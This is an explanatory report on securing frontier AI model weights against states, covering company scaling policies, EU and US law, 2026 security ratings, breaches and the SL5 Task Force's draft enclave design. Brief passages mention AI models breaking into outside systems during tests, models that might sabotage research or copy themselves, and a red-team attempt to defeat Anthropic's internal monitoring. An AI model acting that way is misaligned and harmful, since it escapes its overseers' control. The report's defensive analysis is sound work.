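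| Security required | At least ASL-3 as the company's own plan; about SL4 recommended to the whole industry for novel weapons and automated research | A set of security controls at High, with no RAND level attached | About SL2 for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, SL3 for speeding up AI research, SL4 for automating it |
| Internal use | Covered in risk reports if the model adds significant risk | Some safeguards apply to large-scale internal use at High, and to development at Critical | Covered for large-scale internal use of models that can do AI research |
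| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes also the board and the trust | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Google's internal governance bodies |

Google DeepMind's framework is the easiest to compare with RAND's scale because it names a security level for each threshold. For weapons and cyberattacks, it sets a low level, SL2. RAND doesn't expect an SL2 system to stop insiders or a serious criminal group, and either could pass a stolen model on to people who want to misuse it.

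OpenAI's April 2025 policy did not yet specify security measures for Critical models, and it committed the company to halt further development of any such model until it had specified them. OpenAI has since released Astra, which it judged Critical for cybersecurity. An outsider would therefore most want to know what security OpenAI now requires at that level and which attackers it expects those measures to stop.

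Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for hacking ability. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations as an ability to watch, without a fixed threshold, and the current version leaves them out. Anthropic can add protection for a model that is good at finding software flaws, as it did when it restricted access to Mythos Preview, but the policy doesn't require it to guard such a model's weights more strictly.

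All three companies have reserved the option to do less if competitors do less. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. Google DeepMind says its adoption of the recommended protections may depend on whether others adopt them too. Anthropic's earlier promise had a similar exception, in a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy.

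At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish thresholds for severe risks and to invest in protecting unreleased weights. A few more joined later, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not among the signatories. These three companies also publish the weights of many of their models, and a security condition can apply to those models only until release.

### The insiders Anthropic excluded in May 2025

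Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025. Eight days earlier, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy had narrowed the range of attackers the standard was meant to stop. The standard still covered "basic" insiders but excluded "sophisticated" ones, who have or can request access to "systems that process model weights".

According to Anthropic's change log, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" before the amendment. The amendment's effect depends on the kind of employee.

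| Employee | Before 14 May 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Has no access to systems that process weights and acts alone | Not excluded | In scope |
| Has such access, or can request it, and acts alone | Not excluded | Out of scope |
| Works for a foreign state or is under pressure from one | Excluded if "highly sophisticated" | Out of scope |

The middle row matters most because, after the amendment, Anthropic could meet ASL-3 without showing that it would stop an engineer who works with the weights and decides to sell them. Such an engineer is an obvious suspect in a theft, and could act without a foreign intelligence service.

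Anthropic (2026) calls the amendment "a minor revision" in its change log and gives two reasons. It thought the main danger at CBRN-3 was that many people might gain access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It also thought the few employees capable of stealing a model didn't significantly affect the risk. The standard applied to a second threshold too, the ability to automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic's main worry there was that a model might sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

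Critics objected that Anthropic had lowered the standard just before having to meet it. The timing looks bad, because a threshold policy is useful only if the company can't relax the condition when it becomes inconvenient. The reasoning about numbers is also weak, because one thief is enough to give many people access to an unguarded model, as strangers showed when they shared Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023.

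A better defence of the change is that Anthropic kept two-party authorisation and its other controls on employees with access, so the amendment weakened the company's claims more than its practices. A company that doubts it can stop its most trusted engineers should say so. But Anthropic could have openly admitted that it did not meet the old standard, and the public would have learned more from that than from a footnote.

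### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

The footnote also left unclear who counts as an insider. The ASL-3 standard covers "corporate espionage teams", and some of the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models also build competing ones. In a forum discussion, a critic argued that executives and data-centre staff at these companies could probably obtain the weights, and that Anthropic was therefore probably not meeting its own standard.

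The scope of Anthropic's security standard depends partly on how one reads "access to systems that process model weights". A data-centre technician can walk up to the machines, so on a literal reading the technician is a sophisticated insider and outside the standard's scope. One critic thought this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers had expected 50 to 100. Other parts of the policy treat suppliers and partners' premises separately, which suggests that "insider" means an Anthropic employee.

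An Anthropic employee replied that the term was meant for people with authorised access to the weights, and that most of these people were Anthropic's own staff. The employee didn't know why the policy had been worded differently. On this reading, the policy does require Anthropic to protect against cloud staff who can reach the machines but have no permission to handle the weights. The employee had the impression that Anthropic did so, but didn't know every detail of how it had checked its partners' controls.

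Another participant pointed to Amazon's server design, which gives Amazon staff no way to read customers' data, and to an outside security firm that had found no gaps in it. The critic answered that such designs have often failed against people with unlimited physical access to the hardware. These points can both be true, since a design that keeps administrators out may not stop someone who opens the machine.

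The employee's more basic reply was that, for models at this level of ability, the main worry was individual terrorists and small groups, and that security that keeps out most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat. The critic found this reasonable but said the policy didn't make clear that Anthropic wasn't trying to stop large American competitors from stealing its weights.

Neither side produced evidence about the machines that hold Anthropic's weights, so the dispute remains open. Anthropic could narrow it by stating publicly whether the standard covers a partner's technician and whether an independent team with physical access to a partner's server has tried to extract weights from it.

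### What version 3 changed

Anthropic (2026) published a rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), version 3.0, on 24 February. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The new version no longer contains this general commitment.

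Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

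Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks every developer should do, and the two differ greatly on security. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic recommends protection "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3, which does not cover attacks by states that target the company specifically.

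The company made more limited promises that depend on its competitors. If it is clearly ahead with a model that can automate AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, it will match them. It made no firm promise for what is probably the most likely case, in which a strong competitor has weak protections.

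Public goals and regular reports replace some of the old conditions. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals with target dates, including goals for security. The company says it will grade itself against these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic met one of these goals almost three months early when it finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards on 6 October.

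Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, assessing its models and protections together. The reports must cover an internal model if it poses significantly more risk of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. If Anthropic discovers between reports that it has such a model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. At least 200 employees receive each report without redactions and can compare it with the public version.

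In the August edition, Anthropic raised its estimate of one category of risk from "very low" to "low" after its models attacked outside systems during tests, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). But a higher rating doesn't trigger any particular security measure.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer thezvi mainly complains that nothing in Anthropic's policy stops a release. Anthropic asks developers to make a "strong argument" for safety, but each developer judges its own argument. Someone who badly wants to release a model can usually find an argument that seems strong enough. Anthropic partly accepts this criticism, writing that outside bodies would ideally decide which arguments are adequate.

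Anthropic can still pause releases voluntarily. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. This weakens the claim that a flexible policy will always give way to commercial pressure. But the company can also choose to end the pause, and customers and rivals can't predict either decision from the policy.

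### A threshold crossed in November

The effect of the rewrite became clear when Anthropic crossed its threshold for automated AI research. The company considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress twice as fast as before, and if the speedup plausibly comes largely from automated research and seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, pointed out that Anthropic's documents from the following week seemed to conflict. Its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 said that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this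 assessment is uncertain". A securities filing the next day said that the company had met it, based on the models and progress it expected. Both statements can be correct because the technical report covered a single model, while the filing covered the company's research as a whole.

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would have had to meet at least an ASL-4 Security Standard, which would protect the weights from state-level attackers, before training or deploying a model over a similar threshold. Under version 3.4, it plans ambitious research projects on security, detailed logs of all critical AI development and systematic checks of its models' behaviour. It recommends that the industry adopt security of about SL4 and controls that would stop even a chief executive from misusing a model, but it doesn't require itself to do either.

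Removing this requirement is the most important change to Anthropic's security policy so far. The old rule might not have held, because Anthropic never published the full ASL-4 standard and could lower its requirements if a competitor moved ahead without them. Still, it would have forced the company either to protect its weights against states or to announce that it was lowering its requirements.

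Crossing the threshold can also require an outside review of a Risk Report, but only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that matters to its conclusions. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the threshold for automated research. It based its November decision on future models, so it isn't clear that any current model meets this definition. METR's review shows that Anthropic can seek outside review before the rule requires it.

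### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act is the only main law that directly requires developers to secure their models. This requirement applies to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for these models and their physical infrastructure, but the Act doesn't define "adequate".

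A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains the word in more detail. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't must show this another way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a signatory sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must include outsiders without state backing, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects, given what its models can do. The signatory then puts in place the listed protections or others that achieve the same aims. For unreleased weights, the list includes:

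- a register of every device and location that holds them
- encryption in storage and in transit
- confidential computing during use, where appropriate
- background checks on people who could gain access to them
- independent testing of the defences

The Code's requirement on insiders is stricter than ASL-3 as Anthropic amended it in 2025. The Code doesn't distinguish between basic and sophisticated insiders, so a signatory whose security goal left out the employees closest to the weights would have to explain to regulators why that goal was still adequate. However, the Code doesn't specify how capable an insider the developer has to stop.

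Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning about it. They don't have to apply the security commitment to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption applies the argument that guarding an old model achieves little.

### California, New York and the federal government

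California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside and outside the company. The framework must also cover the risks of using models internally. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, imposes similar duties and sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

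| Measure | Who it covers | When it applies | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | From August 2025; models already on the market have until August 2027 | European Commission since August 2026; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | From January 2026 | State attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
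| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | From January 2027 | State attorney general; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed it | From September 2026 | None |

A developer with €20 billion in yearly turnover could be fined up to €600 million in the EU but at most $1 million for a single violation in California. The EU fine is therefore much more likely to influence security spending, provided that the Commission is willing to argue in court about what "adequate" means.

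California's law makes a company's promises enforceable. If a developer's framework requires two people to approve access to weights, the developer breaks the law by ignoring that requirement. But it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also gives developers an incentive to promise less. In the same essay, thezvi asks whether this is why Anthropic now prefers goals to commitments. Anthropic addresses its compliance with such laws in separate documents, so a court wouldn't necessarily examine its scaling policy.

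California's rules on reporting theft are narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", but stolen weights qualify only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign agency copied a model and used it quietly, the developer would probably not have to report it under these rules, whereas a signatory of the European Code would have to report the same theft within five days.

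No federal law sets a security standard for frontier models. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration said in May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The government can still act quickly in a particular case, as it did with the export controls that interrupted the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

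On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page agreement that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. President Trump called it "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

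Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress go further by requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators embedded in the companies. The legislation would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and slow development at the frontier. Embedded evaluators could help with security as well as safety, because they could see whether a company applies the controls it describes. They would also add to the number of people with inside access, so the company would have to vet them and limit what they could reach.

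The White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws. It had not become law by July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. If Congress adopted it without a federal security duty, developers might no longer be legally required in California and New York to follow the frameworks they publish, and the EU's rules would be the main binding ones left.

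## How well today's defences hold against states

Most of the laws and policies that govern a release let the developer choose its own security goal, so compliance is little evidence of how well its defences work. Outside ratings of OpenAI and Anthropic, reported by the *Financial Times* in December 2026, suggest that both companies can probably keep out most criminals, but not a capable state that makes a serious effort.

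### The December 2026 assessments

The newspaper reported on Friday 4 December that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Two people familiar with the matter supplied the ratings, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. Anthropic disputed how the assessments had been described and said that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems.

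Many outlets repeated the story, including Hindustan Times in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) and Israel's ynet in *חשש בארה"ב* (2026). They all relied on one newspaper article, so their coverage doesn't independently confirm it. Reuters said it could not verify the article, and neither company immediately answered its requests for comment.

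Anthropic's objection is fair, but RAND's lack of access could have made the rating too high as well as too low. RAND may not have known about controls that Anthropic keeps secret, but it also couldn't have seen forgotten copies of the weights, generous exceptions or logs that had stopped recording. Anthropic's published list of controls leaves out some of the company's own caveats, so an assessor who relied on it might well rate the company too highly.

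"Just below SL3" is also an informal description, since an organisation that lacks even one necessary SL3 protection is at SL2. Without seeing the assessments, an outsider can't tell how many measures the companies lacked, or whether RAND was rating their research systems, their public services or both.

Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has researched how both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", and that this was well below what they would need against a state like China. The two unnamed sources had left open the possibility that one or both companies had reached SL3.

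Rosen named three improvements, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026): isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly, and reducing employee access to sensitive information. All three could slow the development of new models. A company could probably cut employee access within months, but isolating its research would mean rebuilding tools that staff use every day. Rosen also wants the government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialist help.

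Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency (NSA), sees a mismatch between AI companies' warnings about the technology and their spending on security. She said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more". *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $380 billion in February. A valuation isn't cash, but companies worth that much can raise money for, say, a larger security team.

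### What Anthropic says it cannot stop

Anthropic had already conceded much of this in its August risk report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the commentary for security specialists, the company puts two kinds of attacker outside the scope of its ASL-3 protections: sophisticated insiders, and states that use chains of new zero-days. Such a chain combines several unknown flaws to get past several barriers, so the defender can't rely on having patched any of them.

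These two exclusions cover the most obvious ways for a state to get the weights. A state with good hackers could exploit flaws that nobody has patched, and a state with good spies could recruit someone who works with the weights.

Anthropic also says that no frontier developer, itself included, is secure enough to stop such attackers. The claim is more convincing about Anthropic than about the others. A company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own defences, especially a few months before its stock-market listing. But Anthropic can't inspect its competitors' systems, and its own shortfall looks less serious if every developer shares it.

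The August statement also supports the December rating, regardless of what access RAND had. SL3 includes stopping insiders, so Anthropic's stated goal is lower than SL3's. Its controls may exceed that goal, but Anthropic has not tried to show publicly that they would meet SL3.

### Comparing Anthropic's controls with RAND's benchmarks

A developer can have some SL4 measures and still fall short of SL3. The table compares what Anthropic has published with some of RAND's suggested benchmarks.

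| Measure | What Anthropic has published | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved software | Only approved programs run on employees' devices | A list of everything installed | Only approved programs run on the systems that hold weights |
| Outgoing data | A network limit of unstated size | Under 1% of the weights' size a year, for people running their own code | About 5% a year over all connections, with hardware enforcing the limit |
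| People who can copy the weights | No figure | At most 20 | No more than at SL3 |
| Changes to sensitive code | Extra review of some changes | A second person approves them | Also a 24-hour wait for code that controls access to weights |
| Security staff | 5.2% of employees in security and related roles (May 2025) | At least two dozen, or 5% of headcount if that is more | About 100, at least ten with experience of state-level attackers |
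| Insiders who work with the weights | Out of scope | In scope | In scope |

*Closing the AI Security Gap* counts Anthropic's allowlisting as an SL4 measure, but describes its egress limits as progress towards SL4 because Anthropic enforces them in the network instead of in hardware. An intruder who takes over the software managing a network may be able to remove a limit set there, but can't use software to raise the capacity of a cable built to carry very little data. The essay adds that OpenAI may be taking similar steps, though OpenAI has published less about them.

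Anthropic comes closest to SL4 in the rows on approved software and outgoing data, although its allowlisting earns only partial credit because it covers different machines. It may just reach SL3 in the staffing row. The copying row can't be scored without a number that Anthropic keeps private, and in the last row Anthropic doesn't claim to meet the SL3 goal.

A company could meet every SL4 benchmark for software, hardware and buildings and still be at SL2 overall if 30 of its employees can copy the weights, ten more than RAND suggests for SL3. An attacker could get around the other defences by bribing or threatening one of those employees, so the company would be above SL2 only if it had some equivalent protection against this.

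The company could then reach SL4 by removing ten people's permissions, which would cost almost nothing but cause some inconvenience. So a low rating doesn't always mean years of work, though it can if no supplier yet sells the missing measure.

RAND's figures are suggestions, and 21 people pose little more risk than 20. An assessor therefore has to judge whether a company's substitute for a missing measure is equally good. That is hard to do from outside the company, so Anthropic's complaint about access matters more for a borderline rating than for a clear failure.

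### Why the gap may widen

Anthropic gives three reasons why its weights may become harder to protect. First, it is adding computing capacity at providers with uneven security. Second, its stricter customer checks and distillation defences make theft more attractive by comparison. Third, models are improving faster than defences, so more attackers will be able to do what only the best can do now.

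Attack methods can spread quickly from states to people with far fewer resources. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-backed campaign in which AI carried out attacks largely by itself. Less than a year later, its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) found the same method in every class of attacker Anthropic had investigated, from state services to individuals. Anthropic mainly sees attackers who use its own products, so its cases aren't a representative sample of all hacking.

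States may also gain from automated discovery of zero-days. IAPS's think-tank paper *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that states have long been able to find or buy zero-days for use against well-defended targets, and it predicts that automated discovery will favour countries with a lot of computing power. A state that now saves its few zero-days for the most important targets could use them more freely if it had hundreds.

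Defenders also have less time to react. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. RAND's lowest security level allows two weeks for most updates. That was sensible when attackers needed months, but a company that took the full two weeks today could be exposed for most of that time.

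The industrial control systems that data centres use for power and cooling are much harder to update than servers. The IAPS paper cites a 2024 survey of 150 respondents about such systems, in which only 15 per cent of organisations applied patches at least monthly. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and a similar share worried about downtime. The survey covered critical infrastructure in general, but data centre operators have the same reason to avoid switching this equipment off.

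The pace of AI progress makes long security projects difficult to plan, because a developer that needs three years to build a secure data centre has to design it for attackers whose tools don't exist yet. According to a British government assessment cited in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months, compared with every eight months previously. Benchmark scores don't translate directly into successful break-ins, however.

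Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers to find flaws in their own software first, and a developer gets its newest model before anyone else. This gives the developer an advantage against attackers who search for software flaws, but helps much less against a bribed engineer. The advantage disappears if an attacker steals the model.

Developers also now hold secrets that intelligence agencies would want for their own sake. Faisal reports that the NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Mehta writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have developed software that can break certain encryption standards. According to ynet, American officials did not consider the threat immediate or widespread.

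A state that stole such a discovery might be able to read encrypted messages it collected years earlier. An egress limit would do almost nothing to protect a mathematical result that fits in a few pages. Companies with secrets like these are also more likely to attract a state's top-priority operations (OC5) than they were in 2024, when RAND drew up the scale.

### What each kind of evidence can prove

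The evidence about developers' security comes from people with very different amounts of access. Companies know the most about their own security, but they decide what to include in their reports. Anthropic's 186-page August report covers events up to 15 July and discloses incidents that outsiders would not otherwise have known about. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi found some of the incidents alarming and praised the company for publishing them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the report but did not.

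An admission of weakness in such a report deserves more trust than a reassurance. In August, Anthropic wrote that its models' break-ins during testing reflected "a failure of operational security", accepting blame it could have tried to place on the partner that ran the tests. But such admissions can be incomplete. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered about the same incidents, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand.

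An outside rating made without inside access, like RAND's, is independent of the company and applies one scale to several companies. It works well for finding gaps in a company's commitments, such as Anthropic's exclusion of insiders, but it can't show whether the controls a company describes are switched on.

Auditors can check this. For example, they might ask for a list of everyone who can request access to the weights, pick some names and confirm that a second person approved each request. But the company usually pays for the audit, and the audit is only as strict as its standard. If the standard excludes sophisticated insiders, a company can pass without any defence against them.

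The hardest evidence to dispute is a successful penetration test, in which hired or invited specialists break in. In September 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, got into OpenAI's systems with the help of a Claude model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they did so as part of a bug-hunting programme. Companies run such programmes so that friendly researchers find flaws before criminals do.

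A team of three is much smaller than the crime syndicate RAND describes, which has ten experienced professionals. If three people can break in using a commercial AI model, OpenAI shouldn't assume that its outer defences would stop a syndicate. But entering some of a company's systems is only one stage of a theft, and the break-in isn't evidence that the researchers could have copied any weights, which should be behind further barriers.

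A failed penetration test shows that one team did not break in under the test's conditions, but it is much weaker evidence that the company could keep out an attacker with 100 specialists. The testers may have had two weeks, a small budget and orders not to bribe anyone, while a state can spend years and ignore such rules.

Reviews by outsiders with inside access can combine several of these methods. The amount of access varies greatly, so the word "independent" isn't very informative on its own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check Anthropic's reasoning but not its systems. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It made no redactions, and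 METR says it didn't change its conclusions.

A METR staff member had run a deeper test in February and March, spending three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring system, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Neither exercise was designed to measure whether a state could steal model weights. A review that did so would need access to the machines and to people who know how intelligence agencies work, and the reviewers would have to keep many of their findings secret. They could still publish a security level for each setting in which the company holds weights, and the number of benchmarks it missed. That would settle much of the dispute about the December ratings without giving attackers a list of flaws.

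### The record of breaches

The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The leaks of Meta's LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu presumably don't count, because they came from people or companies that had received the files legitimately. Nobody has publicly confirmed that an intruder copied the weights of a closed frontier model in any of the known breaches since then.

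Intruders have taken plenty of other things from AI companies and their suppliers.

| When | Target | What was exposed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | Google | Confidential files on AI chips and data-centre software | An outside tip, 19 months after the first uploads |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Staff discussions of the company's technology | A press report more than a year later |
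| November 2025 | Mixpanel, a supplier to OpenAI | Names and email addresses of some API customers | The supplier noticed and told OpenAI |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's data-labelling vendors | Use of Mythos Preview and other models | An outside tip |
| Mid-2026 | Hugging Face | Systems that OpenAI's models broke into during tests | OpenAI's disclosure |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Systems that Hacktron's researchers entered | A bug-hunting programme |

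The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI best shows how a count of known thefts can miss incidents, because the public did not learn of it until *The New York Times* reported it in July 2024. A hacker got into the company's internal messaging system and took details of its technology. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

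A theft of model weights enters the public record as confirmed only if someone notices the intrusion, establishes that the intruder copied the weights, and discloses it. The intruder may have deleted the logs that would show the copying. The company may have legal or commercial reasons to stay quiet, and an intelligence agency that discovers the theft may not want to reveal how it knows.

Suppose someone initially sees a 20 per cent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. If the public would hear about 90 per cent of such thefts, the lack of any confirmed case should lower that estimate to about 2 per cent. If the public would hear about only 30 per cent, it should fall only to about 15 per cent. These starting figures are invented, but the second case is probably closer to the truth for states, given how many secret attacks RAND's interviewees knew of.

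A state that had stolen a model would also have little reason to reveal the theft. It could run the model on its own machines to look for software flaws or analyse intercepted messages, and nobody outside would see the output. If a rival company released a product that behaved like Claude, distillation would be an easier explanation than theft because it is common, so a stolen copy could go unnoticed.

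The absence of confirmed thefts may also reflect a lack of demand. Until recently, a state that wanted a good model could download one less than a year behind the best, or copy a leading model's answers through false accounts, with little risk of a diplomatic crisis. Those alternatives are less attractive when a developer keeps its strongest models for internal use, because outsiders cannot copy their answers or download anything comparable. Years without a confirmed theft of older models are therefore weak evidence that the models developers now guard are safe.

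## Designs meant to withstand the most capable states

SL5 is the only level on RAND's scale meant to withstand a state's top-priority operations, and no frontier developer has reached it. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force published a first attempt to turn the level into requirements that a developer could build to, starting with the measures that take years to prepare.

### The draft standard

The task force is a non-profit effort founded in March 2025. Thiergart leads it with Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Thiergart said in May 2025 that it had about 40 people. By March 2026 its technical track alone had about 100, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and people from data-centre companies.

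*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is at version 0.1 and has six authors, including both leaders. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former NSA cybersecurity director, without implying that any of them endorses the text. They also thank Gil Gekker and Omer Nevo, who both worked on *AI Security Priorities*. Only a small circle of people writes about SL5, so agreement between their papers is weaker evidence than it may look.

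The assumed attacker is RAND's OC5, with about 1,000 experts, years of work and up to $1 billion. The draft covers the models that a developer designates as needing SL5, and the research and software behind them. It also covers the data going in, which an attacker could use to plant a backdoor, and the answers coming out, which could help someone copy the model. It doesn't yet include measures specific to a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself, although many of the defences would also help against such a model.

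The design is mainly intended for a developer close to fully automating AI research. The task force expects a model at that stage to be worth more to the company for internal research than for selling answers, so the design gives much more weight to secrecy than to serving customers.

A company can tighten a login rule in weeks, but it needs years to build a shielded data centre or get a new feature into a chip. The task force therefore wants developers to start on the slow items now, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft lists additions to a US government catalogue of security controls but leaves most ordinary controls for later versions, so a developer that met every requirement in version 0.1 would still fall short of SL5.

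### Weight enclaves

The design centres on weight enclaves, which are isolated groups of machines. All direct work with the protected weights must happen inside them, including training, fine-tuning, answering requests and studying a model's internal workings. The machines run only code that the developer has tested and signed, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. A researcher who can now change one line and see the result a minute later would have to wait for testing and a signature.

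Hardware caps how much data can leave an enclave, so the limit should hold even if nobody notices a theft. The draft lets each developer set the limit. Copying a two-terabyte model would take 40 months at the 50 gigabytes a month that RAND suggested for an isolated SL5 network.

The same cap would severely restrict research. Fifty gigabytes is about 12.5 billion tokens of uncompressed text. About 100 copies of a model, each writing 50 tokens a second around the clock, would use up the allowance. Compression would help, but a developer running thousands of AI agents would still reach the limit.

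The task force suggests several ways to save data:

- removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave
- sending out only combined results
- moving systems that need a lot of data inside
- sending out a plan for an experiment and having less capable models outside carry it out

These savings have drawbacks. For example, safety staff read a model's reasoning to check its behaviour, so they or their monitoring software would have to work inside the enclave. The cap also works only if the weights are much larger than the output researchers need. The draft acknowledges that a developer would need other controls if this stopped being true.

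### Accelerators that keep data from their host

Inside an enclave, the accelerator should protect the weights from its host computer. It would decrypt incoming data internally and encrypt the results before the host could read them. It would also encrypt traffic to other accelerators, reject unsigned code and resist physical tampering around its computing cores, where the data has to be unencrypted.

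Today's confidential computing falls short of this. According to the draft, memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on protections in the host's main processor. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, showed a way to avoid trusting the main processor, but it is still far from a chip that developers can buy in large numbers.

Chip companies have to add these features before they finalise a design, so a developer that waits until the chips are on sale is too late to influence them. To prevent permitted operations from adding up to a leak, the task force suggests either checking that they run in an approved order or allowing only programs verified as safe in combination. Researchers would lose some freedom, because they often write new accelerator code to speed up training, and each new program would have to pass this check.

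### The air-gapped network

The enclaves sit within a larger air-gapped network, which has no connection to the outside world. In this network, people and AI agents can run untested code in confined environments, but they can reach the protected model only through the enclave's narrow interface. The task force hopes to preserve fast experimentation here. The air gap protects the code, results and algorithmic insights from this work, which are small enough to leak out despite an egress limit.

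Researchers would have no internet access. Anything from outside, such as training data or software, would go into a separate staging area, where automated tools would screen it and people would review what the tools flag. The task force admits that nobody can yet reliably detect attacks hidden in data, and that the best available methods fail against sophisticated attackers. The screening would therefore delay work, and a state might still get past it. The developer would at least have a record of which version of the detector screened which data, and could rescan the data when better tools arrive.

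The network has no publicly accessible systems, so to release a model, a developer would have to move a copy of the weights to ordinary serving machines. The model would then be only as secure as those machines. RAND's proposed tamper-proof device would close this gap if someone could build it. Thiergart considered it an open question whether anyone could keep running a model for users at SL5 at all.

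The design therefore suits models that a developer has not yet released or never will. A company could keep its strongest model in an enclave and sell a weaker one. A thief who broke into the public service would then get the less valuable weights.

### Shielded buildings

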